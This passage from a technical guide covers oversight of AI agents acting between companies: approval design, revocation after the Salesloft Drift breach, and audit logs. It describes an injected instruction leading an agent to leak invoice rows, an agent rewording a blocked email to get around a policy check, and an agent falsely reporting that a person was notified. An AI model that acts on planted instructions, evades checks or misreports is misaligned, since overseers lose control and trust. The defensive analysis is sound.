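The approver should usually work for the company that would suffer from a mistake. An engineer at the provider should approve a restart, because a bad one would affect all the provider's merchants. If the agent asks the provider to change the bank account that receives the retailer's money, someone at the retailer should approve the change, because the retailer would bear the loss from a mistake.

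Some actions need approval from both the retailer and the provider. For example, refunding a whole day's orders spends the retailer's money and could also be a fraud that the provider would notice first. But two approvals take longer, and each approver may assume the other has looked carefully, so asking both is worthwhile only when each has something different to check.

Whoever decides has to answer through a channel that the requester cannot use, which was missing in the BodySnatcher attack.

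### A2A's authorization pause

Besides requiring permission checks on each operation, A2A lets an agent stop in the middle of a task and ask for authorization. In the invented example, this would work as follows:

1. The provider's agent changes the task's state to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and attaches a message explaining what it needs.
2. The retailer's incident agent receives the paused task. It can correct or reject the request, supply the authorization itself, or contact a person or another service.
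3. If the incident agent is doing this work for another agent, it can pause its own task in the same way. The request then travels up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide.
4. The approval, which A2A calls a credential, goes back to the provider's agent, preferably over a separate secure channel. If it travelled down the chain instead, every agent on the way might be able to read it.
5. The provider's agent continues. It doesn't have to wait for another message, so the retailer's agent should keep watching the task or it may not notice that the restart has begun.

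The chain leads back to whoever asked for the work, here the retailer, so if the provider relies on the pause alone, its own engineer may never see the request. A2A treats the pause as a fallback and also allows an agent to message a person directly. AGNTCY's software has a "Needs Approval" rule that sends a notification to a registered device, and the provider could use a similar rule to reach its on-call engineer.

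The pause does not guarantee that a person is involved. For example, a gateway policy from the software company MuleSoft uses the pause to require a second access token, which a program could supply.

According to AGNTCY, the current draft of the A2A specification does not define an approval's scope, format, period of validity or method of withdrawal. Under the draft, an agent must not treat a task's pause as permission, or assume that a credential obtained during the pause covers later messages in the same task. An implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension can define the details the draft omits. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) proposes signed, verifiable credentials for this purpose.

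### Reusing an approval

Suppose the provider's engineer approves a restart of "payments-api" at 14:05, and the runbook system records only that the task has approval. At 14:10 the agent, still working on that task, requests a restart of "merchant-reports". The system finds the earlier approval and runs the job, although nobody approved the second restart.

To prevent this, the approval must name the task, the action and the target, and it must expire. Say the approval expires at 14:20:

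| Later request | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Restart "payments-api" for a different incident | The task doesn't match |
| Run "rollback-release" on "payments-api" | The action doesn't match |
| Restart "merchant-reports" | The target doesn't match |
| Restart "payments-api" at 15:30 | The approval has expired |
| Restart "payments-api" a second time at 14:12 | Only a limit of one use |

AGNTCY has published a sketch of a human approval for restarting a service called "payments-api". The approval records the person who approved, the chain of agents, the task, the action and the service, and it expires 30 minutes after the pause. AGNTCY's software does not issue these approvals yet, and the sketch has no field that limits how many times an approval can be used.

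*Agenra* (2026) presents a policy language for agents in which a reviewer's permit covers one operation with exact inputs and is used up even if the call fails. After a failed restart, an engineer would have to approve another attempt. This is annoying during an outage but sensible, since the failure may have changed the situation. The system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also ties an approval to the current state of the task, so the approval becomes invalid if that state changes.

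People also reuse approvals on purpose. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission prompts. In a separate count, 5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows any shell command, and a further 43% had rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which permits almost as much. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options widen what an agent may do without the user noticing.

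### What the approver needs to see

A prompt that reads "Allow restart-service?" gives the engineer almost nothing to judge. A better one might contain this:

| Item | What the provider's engineer sees |
|---|---|
| Objective | "Restore card payments at checkout", as stated by the retailer |
| Action and target | Run "restart-service" on "payments-api", once, before 14:20 |
| Agents involved | The retailer's incident agent, then its payments sub-agent |
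| Effect | All merchants lose service for about a minute |
| Can it be undone? | No; payments in progress will fail, and the backlog starts again |

Some evidence suggests that this kind of information helps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who can't see the earlier steps.

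Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

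Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Arranging them around the consequence probably helped too, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, the log and the rearranged version each led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

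Hossain and colleagues took their facts from a trusted recorder, never from what the agent reported. This is harder between companies, because the provider can record what its own systems receive but must rely on the retailer for the objective, which a tricked agent could misstate. The prompt should therefore label the objective as the retailer's claim. The objective also cannot limit what the approval permits, because software cannot reliably check whether a restart serves an objective like "restore card payments".

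Poor approval prompts already contribute to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone and letting people distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If the provider's engineer refuses the restart, they should specify whether the retailer's agent may ask again in ten minutes or should stop trying to restart the service.

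### When nobody answers

If silence counted as approval, an attacker would only have to send the request while the on-call engineer was asleep, or bury it among hundreds of others. The provider also can't tell whether an engineer who doesn't reply has read the request. In Trilogy AI's *Federation Without Governance Is a Loaded Gun*, OGP's developer David Proctor describes his agent telling a friend's agent that "David has been notified" when he had not been. Under a rule that treated silence as consent, the friend's agent could have acted on that false report.

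A2A's rules set no deadline for the approval pause, so the provider has to choose one. After the deadline, the runbook system should refuse the request and ignore any later approval. The refusal should state clearly that nobody responded, so that the retailer's agent can alert a person instead of waiting or looking for another way to get the action done.

This rule will sometimes leave checkout down longer than necessary. The provider can reduce that risk by alerting a second engineer before the deadline, and the retailer can still telephone. The deadline also has to suit the route the request takes. AGNTCY's device notification has a short timer, which could expire while an A2A request is still travelling up a chain of agents.

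### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue* as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites figures showing that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, while the August 2026 announcement gives a rate of 97%. A high rate does not prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

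In a controlled trial, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so requiring human approval as well as the classifier's would have blocked very few additional commands.

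The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer guarding a payment system. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic sells the product that did better. Willison, a software developer and blogger, points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

Attention may also fade over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews in which 400 people repeatedly checked code written by AI agents. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The study had no direct measure of code quality, so the agents may simply have improved. The researchers consider habituation more likely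 because reviewers who became more approving also wrote fewer comments.

### Choosing which requests to send to a person

Suppose the provider's runbook system receives 1,000 requests a day from all its merchants, and an engineer spends 20 seconds on each:

1,000 × 20 s = 20,000 s ≈ 5.6 hours

If 3% of the requests are irreversible and the engineer sees only those:

1,000 × 0.03 × 20 s = 600 s = 10 minutes

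At 20 seconds per request, an engineer who saw every request would reach the fiftieth after about 17 minutes, and by that stage Anthropic's testers were missing 95% of the dangerous commands. Twenty seconds is optimistic, since Hossain and colleagues measured 33 seconds for their best prompt. At 33 seconds, the full load would take 9.2 hours and the smaller load of 30 requests would take about 17 minutes. The engineer could spend two minutes on each of those 30 requests and finish in an hour.

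However, the selection can miss harmful requests. Whether an action is reversible may depend on when it runs. A restart that is harmless on most days can lose work when there is a backlog. No later command can undo a disclosure, so a request that only reads data can be harmful even if it looks safe. Several reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible result, as in the invoice example.

The software that sorts the requests can also make mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort tools by their consequences and simulated rules that blocked whole categories. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. At that rate, about four of the provider's 30 daily irreversible requests would run without anyone seeing them. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate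 might be lower for ordinary ones. The provider can avoid much of the problem by having engineers label each runbook by hand.

### Approving a class in advance

The other 970 requests also need a decision. The provider can approve low-risk classes of requests in advance, which lets engineers test a runbook and discuss its effects without an outage in progress. However, they cannot know what conditions will be like when a request arrives. An engineer who decides case by case can take those conditions into account, but may be tired or in a hurry.

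Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that they tended to either prompt users frequently or rely on automated review that users could barely see or control. Some companies have built systems that fall between the two. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person.

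Fewer prompts do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In a trial by Yan, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group had to allow or deny every action. Another saw only the actions that a model had flagged. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

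The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but its block rate for the seven unwanted actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on every action. It also blocked fewer than the group with the model, although that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unwanted actions they were asked about. The trial does not show why they approved so many. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment.

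Grouping actions into classes saves approvers effort only when a class's rule can allow or deny an action without asking a person. The provider could allow "check-status" every time, allow two restarts of "merchant-reports" an hour while monitoring confirms a fault, ask a person about every restart of "payments-api", and never let an outside agent delete payment records. It should base these classes on what each runbook can do and review them when a runbook changes. A long record of approvals is a poor reason to stop asking. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a considered preference.

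## Withdrawing trust

Suppose the retailer phones the payments provider to say that someone has stolen its incident agent's key. The provider had a reason for every permission it gave that agent, but it now has to revoke them all before the thief uses them. Hundreds of companies had to do something similar after the Salesloft Drift breach of August 2025.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

Salesloft's AI chat agent, Drift, talks to potential customers on companies' websites. Each company gave Drift an OAuth token for the company's own Salesforce account, where many also keep their support cases. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarizes an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the companies' tokens.

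The tokens were genuine, so each customer's Salesforce account accepted the attacker as Drift. Okta, which sells identity software, points out that each organization checked the tokens on its own and had no way to share what it found with the others. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The main dates come from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and from accounts by two affected companies, Cloudflare (2025) and PagerDuty (Parekh, 2025, *Salesloft’s Drift Integration Security Incident Impacting Some PagerDuty Salesforce Data*).

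| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 8–18 | The attacker copies data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| August 9 | The attacker uses Drift Email tokens to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| August 17 | The attacker exports the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens; Salesloft warns PagerDuty of a possible problem |
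| August 23 | Salesloft and Salesforce notify Cloudflare; PagerDuty learns that the breach exposed its data |
| August 28 | Google confirms the theft of the Drift Email tokens and revokes them |

Cloudflare heard about the breach three days after the revocation, but its Salesforce data was not exposed during that delay. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) states that the revocation ended the attacker's access through the Drift app, and Cloudflare saw no activity after August 17. An account from the security company Zscaler is hard to reconcile with this. In CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, Zscaler says it revoked its own Drift token about a week after the theft ended, when the mass revocation should already have disabled it. Zscaler adds that revoking the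 token made no real difference by then.

The delay still mattered for other credentials. Customers had pasted 104 Cloudflare API tokens into support cases. These tokens stayed valid until Cloudflare found and replaced them between August 26 and 29, at least nine days after the export. Cloudflare found no suspicious use of them, but earlier notice would have let it start looking sooner.

Access also remained possible outside Salesforce. The Drift Email tokens stayed valid eight days longer than the Salesforce tokens. Some customers had connected Drift to other products with API keys that Salesloft could not revoke, so it had to ask those customers to revoke them. Elastic, a software company, received no notice that it was affected and found an exposed email account through its own investigation.

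Salesforce could revoke the tokens of hundreds of customers in one day because it had issued them all and ran the accounts that accepted them. The retailer and the payments provider share no such platform, so each has to withdraw trust separately, within its own systems.

### Four ways to withdraw

"Revoke the retailer's access" could mean four different things at the provider:

| Act | What it stops | What it can leave in place |
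|---|---|---|
| End the peer relationship | New connections from the retailer | Tokens that some system still accepts; queued and running jobs |
| Remove one grant | New requests for "restart-service" | The retailer's other grants; restarts already accepted |
| Revoke one token | Requests that use that token | The grant, so the agent can get another token |
| Stop a running job | That job | All of the retailer's authority, so the agent can ask again |

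NCFED's sever action, for example, covers only the first row.

The Drift breach shows how easily a credential can remain active after the business relationship has ended. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security, but had left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes another former customer in much the same position, which ended the token's access only when it learned of the breach.

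In its first notice, Salesloft announced that it had revoked the Salesforce connections, and it asked customers to log in and reconnect. But Mandiant dates the intrusion from March 22 to September 5, so a customer who reconnected in August may have given a new token to a system that the attacker could still reach. None of the companies reports that this led to further theft. Salesforce later disabled the Drift integration.

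Withdrawing trust broadly is quick but interrupts harmless work. Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's other products, although investigators had found no malicious activity in them. Customers then had to reconcile their records before reconnecting.

After the retailer's phone call, the provider should remove the grants first, then revoke the tokens and cancel queued jobs, and then deal with any running job. If it started with the running job, the thief could request another.

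### How long a stolen credential works

Some receivers check tokens *offline*, which means that they verify the signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued the token. Such a receiver does not notice a revocation. Its exposure to a thief is:

exposure = D + N + max(L, C)

D is the detection delay, from the theft until someone notices. N is the notice delay, from then until the issuing server is notified and stops issuing tokens. L is the remaining life of the newest token. C is the cache delay, how long the receiver keeps reusing a saved approval. The thief can get in with either the token or the saved approval, so access ends only when both have expired.

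Suppose the thief steals the agent's key at 09:00 and uses it to get new tokens. The retailer notices the theft at 11:00, and the provider's authorization server receives the report at 11:30, just after issuing one last token. Saved approvals last five minutes.

| How the runbook system checks tokens | Calculation in minutes | Access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, 15-minute tokens | 120 + 30 + max(15, 5) = 165 | 11:45 |
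| Offline, 24-hour tokens | 120 + 30 + max(1,440, 5) = 1,590 | 11:30 the next day |
| Asks the issuer on every call | 120 + 30 + 0 = 150 | 11:30 |

Checking authorization on every call shortens the exposure by a day compared with 24-hour tokens, but by only 15 minutes compared with 15-minute tokens. With short tokens, most of the exposure comes from the two hours before anyone notices the problem. Slow detection also accounted for most of the exposure in the Drift incident, where 12 days passed between the first known theft and the revocation. Shorter access tokens alone would probably not have helped much there, because the attacker had also stolen refresh tokens.

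*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests budgeting for the number of operations a thief could complete, which is the rate of operations multiplied by the sum of the token's lifetime and the revocation delay. If the provider allows two restarts an hour, a 24-hour token and a 30-minute revocation delay permit 2 × 24.5 = 49 restarts after the retailer has noticed the theft. With a 15-minute token and the same delay, the figure is 1.5.

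The provider can cut off access sooner than the formula predicts if its runbook system also checks the peer grant on every request. Removing the grant then blocks even a token that has 23 hours left. This does not help when the retailer wants to cut off only one sub-agent, because the grant still covers that sub-agent's token.

Asking the issuer on every call reduces availability. The runbook system has to fail closed, or an attacker could make a revoked token usable again by blocking the connection. If the authorization server were reachable 99.9% of the time, the runbook system would refuse every remote request for almost nine hours a year, and those hours might well coincide with the network fault that stopped checkout. Without this check, an agent that already holds a 24-hour token can work through most such outages, while one with a 15-minute token soon needs a new one. The provider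 could let the runbook system reuse the issuer's last answer for a few minutes, but that brings back the cache delay.

Some controls stop a stolen token before anyone detects the theft. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried to access Okta's Salesforce account with a stolen Drift token but failed because the account accepted connections only from approved IP addresses. Okta adds that this restriction took significant effort to set up and that many software vendors do not offer it. It also recommends proof of possession, which would have helped in the Drift case only if the attacker could not steal the private keys too.

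### Security event signals

Companies can shorten the delay in notifying each other by replacing phone calls with automated messages. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines messages that report changes to a session or credential, such as an administrator ending a session. The receiver first subscribes to the sender's events. When something changes, the sender transmits a signed message that identifies the person or program concerned. The receiver checks the signature, finds the matching account in its own records and decides what to do.

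Okta promotes a wider profile, called IPSIE, that includes such signals and a standard way to revoke tokens. Okta argues that a Drift token known to be compromised could have been revoked instantly in every connected application. This depends on someone discovering the compromise first. Signals sent on August 20 would have given Cloudflare three more days to search for exposed credentials, but the attacker had already finished copying its data. The signals might have helped more with the email tokens and API keys if Salesloft had realized that those were at risk too.

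Between organizations, CAEP has further limits:

- Both companies have to set up the connection in advance, which makes it another trust relationship to maintain.
- They need a common way to identify the agent. A message about "incident-agent-7" is useless if the provider knows it only by a merchant number.
- The message does not oblige the receiver to act. The provider could cut off the agent, hold its requests for an engineer or do nothing.
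- An attacker who controls the retailer's server can suppress the messages, so the provider cannot treat silence as a sign that all is well.

The provider should probably let a signal reduce the retailer's access automatically but require a person to restore it. A false alarm then blocks some of the retailer's remote restarts, and an attacker cannot restore access by forging an all-clear.

### Withdrawing one link in a chain

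Revocation gets harder once agents have passed authority to one another. Suppose the retailer's incident agent and its capacity-planning agent have each authorized an outside company's monitoring agent to run "check-status" on "payments-api". The monitoring agent has in turn authorized a reporting agent at a third company. The retailer now withdraws the incident agent's authorization.

A simple cascade would cut off the monitoring agent and everything below it, even though the capacity-planning agent still wants the checks. Liu and colleagues propose that a shared agent should keep its access while another valid path leads to it. If *G* is the network of delegations and *e* is the withdrawn link, the agents that lose access are:

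T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here, reach(G) is the set of agents that a chain of valid delegations connects to a trusted starting point, and the backslash means "except". In the example, no agent loses access, but without the capacity-planning agent, both the monitoring agent and the reporting agent would. A cascade that covered only the retailer's own agents would miss both.

Software must also evaluate simultaneous withdrawals together. If the retailer withdraws both authorizations at once and the software checks each one separately, it will find another valid path each time and won't cut off any agent. When Liu and colleagues tested separate checks on random networks, the checks missed at least one agent in about 21% of batches.

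The researchers also recorded 500 runs of multi-agent workflows. In 320 test withdrawals where the shared agent had another valid path, VERA's rule always preserved its access and a simple cascade always removed it. The researchers counted an outcome as correct when it matched their rule, so these scores follow from the definitions. The more useful finding is that agents were shared in 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input, although the researchers chose the workflows. They also found shared steps in 31 of 47 workflow graphs extracted from other developers' software, which suggests that the problem is not rare.

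The rule fits only when either authorization is enough by itself. If the provider required both, losing one should end the access. The rule is also wrong if someone has taken over the monitoring agent, because every path to that agent is then dangerous and the provider should block the agent itself. The provider must also apply the rule to each permission separately. If the incident agent had also passed on "restart-service", the monitoring agent should lose that permission and keep "check-status".

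VERA determines who should lose access but does not send withdrawals to receivers. A receiver can check the result from signed records without calling a central server, but the result is exact only for the withdrawals that have reached that receiver. Capability chains have the same weakness when a receiver checks them offline.

### Stopping a runbook halfway

As Zhou and Zhang point out, revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted. Only the service carrying out the request can do that, and stopping at once may be the worst choice. Suppose "restart-service" holds back new payments, waits for current ones to finish, stops "payments-api", starts it again, tests it and then readmits payments. The right response depends on how far it has got:

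| Progress when the withdrawal arrives | Effect of stopping at once | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the queue | None | Cancel the job |
| Holding back new payments | The service is running but takes no payments | Roll back by readmitting payments |
| Service stopped | No merchant can take card payments | Finish the restart |
| Service started but not tested | Payments stay blocked | Run the test, then readmit payments |

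The engineers who write the runbook should decide this for each step in advance, because whoever receives the retailer's call will have little time to work it out. They should also make an exception for a runbook an attacker has altered, since finishing it could do more harm than an outage.

A data export calls for the opposite approach. It cannot be rolled back, but stopping it halfway damages nothing and may keep some records from the thief.

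A withdrawal can also arrive while the provider is unsure whether a restart happened. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking the grant prevents a retry but does not show whether the first attempt succeeded. They recommend keeping a record of the unresolved request and continuing to count it against any shared limit. The provider should therefore count an uncertain restart toward that hour's limit of two until it has checked the service.

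Finishing or rolling back also requires authority. If every step of the runbook used the retailer's token, revoking that token after the third step would leave "payments-api" switched off and the runbook unable to restart it. The provider should use the retailer's authority only to decide whether the job may begin. The steps should then run under the provider's own account, limited to this runbook and this service, so that the provider can revoke the retailer's access immediately and still restart "payments-api".

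## Auditing trust settings and remote runs

When the retailer reports a stolen key, the provider can check its settings to find what the thief could have started and its logs to find what the thief did start. Neither audit can replace the other, because a dangerous grant that nobody has used will not appear in the logs, and an audit of current settings will miss a grant that someone added on Monday, used, and removed on Tuesday.

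### Mapping who can reach whom

Trust settings form a *directed graph*, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a system, and an arrow from one system to another means the first may request actions on the second.

Suppose the retailer and the provider have six systems each, and every system trusts all the others in its own company. An engineer then allows the retailer's incident agent to trigger actions on the provider's helpdesk agent. This opens one path between the companies, unless trust is transitive. In that case, any of the retailer's six systems can reach any of the provider's six through those two agents, so the change opens 6 × 6 = 36 paths.

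A second arrow in the same direction would add no new paths to the transitive graph, because all 36 already exist. But with both arrows in place, removing only one would close none of those paths. An auditor should therefore recalculate the whole graph after an arrow is removed.

Turning off transitive trust does not fully solve this. An agent that acts on one system's messages and sends requests to another creates an indirect path, whatever the settings say:

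| Agents that relay requests | Paths between the companies |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Only the incident agent | 6 |
| Only the helpdesk agent | 6 |
| Both | 36 |

Each arrow also needs a label listing the actions it permits. If tokens narrow authority at every hop, a path allows an action only when every arrow along it lists that action. If an agent instead relays requests under its own authority, only the last arrow has to list the action. The provider's helpdesk agent could give the retailer a route to "restart-service" in this way. The auditor should assume that any agent that reads free text can relay requests under its own authority.

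*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a different graph, in which the points are actions in a single workflow and the arrows show data passing between them. An auditor can build such a graph from the logs and compare it with the settings graph. If the logs contain a request between two systems with no arrow between them in the settings graph, the settings audit missed a route.

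### Automated reasoning about policies

A large company has too many policies to map by hand. IAM Access Analyzer, a tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), reports each resource whose policy admits someone from outside a *zone of trust*, which the customer sets as either one account or a whole organization. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the tool translates policies into logical statements and runs them through *solvers*, programs that determine whether any set of values can make a statement true. A solver can cover all possible requests at once, including one from the single account that fits a careless condition, which an engineer trying sample requests might miss.

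The external analysis does not use access logs, so it reports possible outside access even if nobody has used it. It also does not check how the outside account is set up. In the rare cases where it cannot determine whether a policy allows outside access, it reports the policy anyway.

Relays are harder to find. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, the external analysis treats all sharing inside the zone of trust as safe. It therefore reports nothing if the provider's own helpdesk agent can start runbooks. AWS's paid internal analysis could show that the agent has access to the runbook system. But no access policy records that the agent takes instructions from merchants' messages, so neither analysis reveals that the retailer can trigger a restart through the agent. The provider has to ask each agent's owner who can send the agent text, and record those connections itself.

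The tool also misses grants that the provider keeps in its own runbook software, and resources in any AWS region where nobody has turned on the external analysis.

### Requests that must fail

Policy analysis assumes that the software enforces the policy correctly. A *negative test* checks this by sending a request that the receiver must refuse:

| Test | What the tester sends | Where the provider should refuse |
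|---|---|---|
| Unknown peer | A request signed with a key the provider has never registered | Sender's key |
| Wrong audience | A genuine token for the provider's test system | Audience |
| After revocation | An unexpired token that worked until the provider removed the grant | Peer grant |

Each test request should differ from a permitted one in only one respect, and the tester should send the permitted one too. Otherwise a misspelled runbook name could cause the refusal and hide a broken audience check. The provider can also repeat the revocation test every minute to compare the real delay with its calculated exposure time. A dry run like Runtime Cloud's preflight is safer, but it tests only the sender's rules.

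Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested similar requests in a simulated federation of universities' agents. They used five older language models and ran up to 75 trials of each attack:

| Request that should fail | Stopped without the relevant check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| No key | 20% | 100% |
| Certificate from an authority outside the federation | 56% | 100% |
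| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Request from a revoked partner | 37% | 93% |

Without the relevant check, a request failed only when a language model happened to refuse it. Someone who sent a single request with an expired certificate would have seen a refusal about half the time, even though nothing checked the date. A negative test should therefore examine the reason for the refusal and confirm that the request never reached a model.

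The 93% figure is probably too low, because the judges returned no verdict in four of the five trials counted as failures. All five judges were language models, and four of them also served as agents in the tests, so the scoring was not fully independent. The checks did not noticeably obstruct legitimate tasks, which succeeded 92% of the time with the checks and 91% without them.

*EAIR* (2026) describes a way to test relays. A requester with few rights asks an assistant for planning help, without requesting private data. The assistant can search only a public directory, so it has to consult a specialist agent that can read full records. Four fields in each record contain unique marker strings, so a marker in a reply shows that private data has leaked. The provider could plant similar markers in its merchant records and ask its helpdesk agent innocent questions from a florist's account.

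A negative test sends a request that should be denied, so if the check is broken, the remote system carries out the request. If the provider ran these tests against "payments-api", a broken check would let them restart the service for every merchant. It is safer to run them against a dummy service behind the same checks, and to test rules specific to "payments-api" with a harmless action such as "check-status".

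### Drift and unused grants

*Configuration drift* occurs when live settings come to differ from the approved version. To detect it, the provider can store the approved version separately, export the live settings regularly and compare the two. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend comparing the registry of approved agents with the agents running.

A text comparison can miss a change in access, such as when a new controller falls under an existing `site-b/*` rule. AWS offers a check that reports whether an updated policy grants access that the existing one did not. However, if an intruder has already changed the live policy, comparing an update with it will miss the access the intruder added. The provider should instead compare each update with the last version that its platform engineers approved.

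Access Analyzer usually examines a changed policy within about 30 minutes, but it can take up to 24 hours if it misses the change notification. Someone could add a grant, use it and delete it in that time, so the provider needs a log of every change as well as regular snapshots.

Access Analyzer can also list roles, keys and permissions that nobody has used for a chosen number of days. Because permission for a rarely needed restart would look unused, the provider should set a longer limit for emergency permissions and give each permission an owner and a review date. The permission should lapse if the owner does not renew it by that date, despite reminders. *Control 2.17* recommends that companies using Microsoft's agents start with an inventory of all outside trust relationships and save a record of the final settings when a relationship ends.

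### Joining two logs

For an audit of runs, both companies have to record the same request from their own side. These invented entries describe a restart that the provider refused:

| Field | Retailer's log | Provider's log |
|---|---|---|
| Request ID | r-4817 | r-4817 |
| Requester | Incident agent | The retailer's incident agent |
| Actor chain | Incident agent, then payments sub-agent | The same, marked as the retailer's claim |
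| Grant | Permission to send restart requests | Grant 31, for restarts of "payments-api" |
| Policy version | Sending policy 12 | Runbook policy 40 |
| Decision | Send | Refuse: settlement batch running |
| Parameters | "restart-service", "payments-api" | "restart-service", "payments-api" |
| Result | Refusal received | No job started |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, no number of entries can show whether anyone broke the rule. For example, the provider cannot check that an engineer approved every restart of "payments-api" if its log has no field for approvals. If the log omits the policy version, an auditor might judge last month's restart by this month's rules.

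The log should include refusals because they change how later entries should be read. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent changes the text, tries again and gets a person's approval. A log containing only the sent email would not show that the agent may have been working around the policy. Nguyen and Husain's log has this weakness because it records only allowed actions. It also omits who delegated to whom.

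The retailer's ordinary code creates a new request ID for each attempt, and the provider copies it into its own log so that entries in the two logs can be matched. The idempotency key links several attempts at the same restart. For longer chains of agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record with one ID for the whole workflow, one for the current task and one for the task that called it.

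When the companies compare their logs, they may find three kinds of mismatch:

- **The parameters differ.** Something changed the request on the way, or one log is wrong.
- **Only the retailer has the ID.** The request got lost, or the provider failed to record it.
- **Only the provider has the ID.** Someone may have used the retailer's credential without going through the retailer's checks.

The last mismatch can reveal a stolen credential that looked valid when the provider received it. An attacker could copy an ID from a real request, so the companies should also look for duplicate IDs. These checks don't work if the receiver keeps no record, as happened with Copilot Studio's Connected Agents.

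*AI Identity* (2026) notes that no standard for exchanging such records between organizations has been widely adopted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for keeping the records consistent to whoever runs the *orchestration layer*, the software that coordinates the agents. That is clear enough within one company, but the retailer and the provider each run their own orchestration layer. Their contract should therefore specify which fields to record, how long each company keeps the records and how quickly it must share them after an incident.

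The companies can begin by exchanging IDs, times and parameter hashes instead of full logs. But a hash hides very little when a parameter has only a few possible values, because anyone can hash a guess such as "payments-api" and look for a match.

Rehearsing an investigation is a good way to find missing log fields before an incident. *Control 2.17* recommends a monthly review of logs from outside agents and, for regulated firms, a quarterly exercise in reconstructing what happened.

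### Append-only logs and signed receipts

An intruder who restarts a service may also try to delete the evidence. An *append-only log* accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Many such logs use a *hash chain*, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

In a hash-chained log, editing an entry changes its hash and every hash after it. But an intruder could remove the newest entries without breaking the chain, because no later hashes depend on them. Someone who controls the whole log, including any signing key, could also rebuild it from the beginning. The provider can guard against both by sending the retailer its latest hash every few minutes. If the provider then altered any entry covered by that hash, the retailer could prove it.

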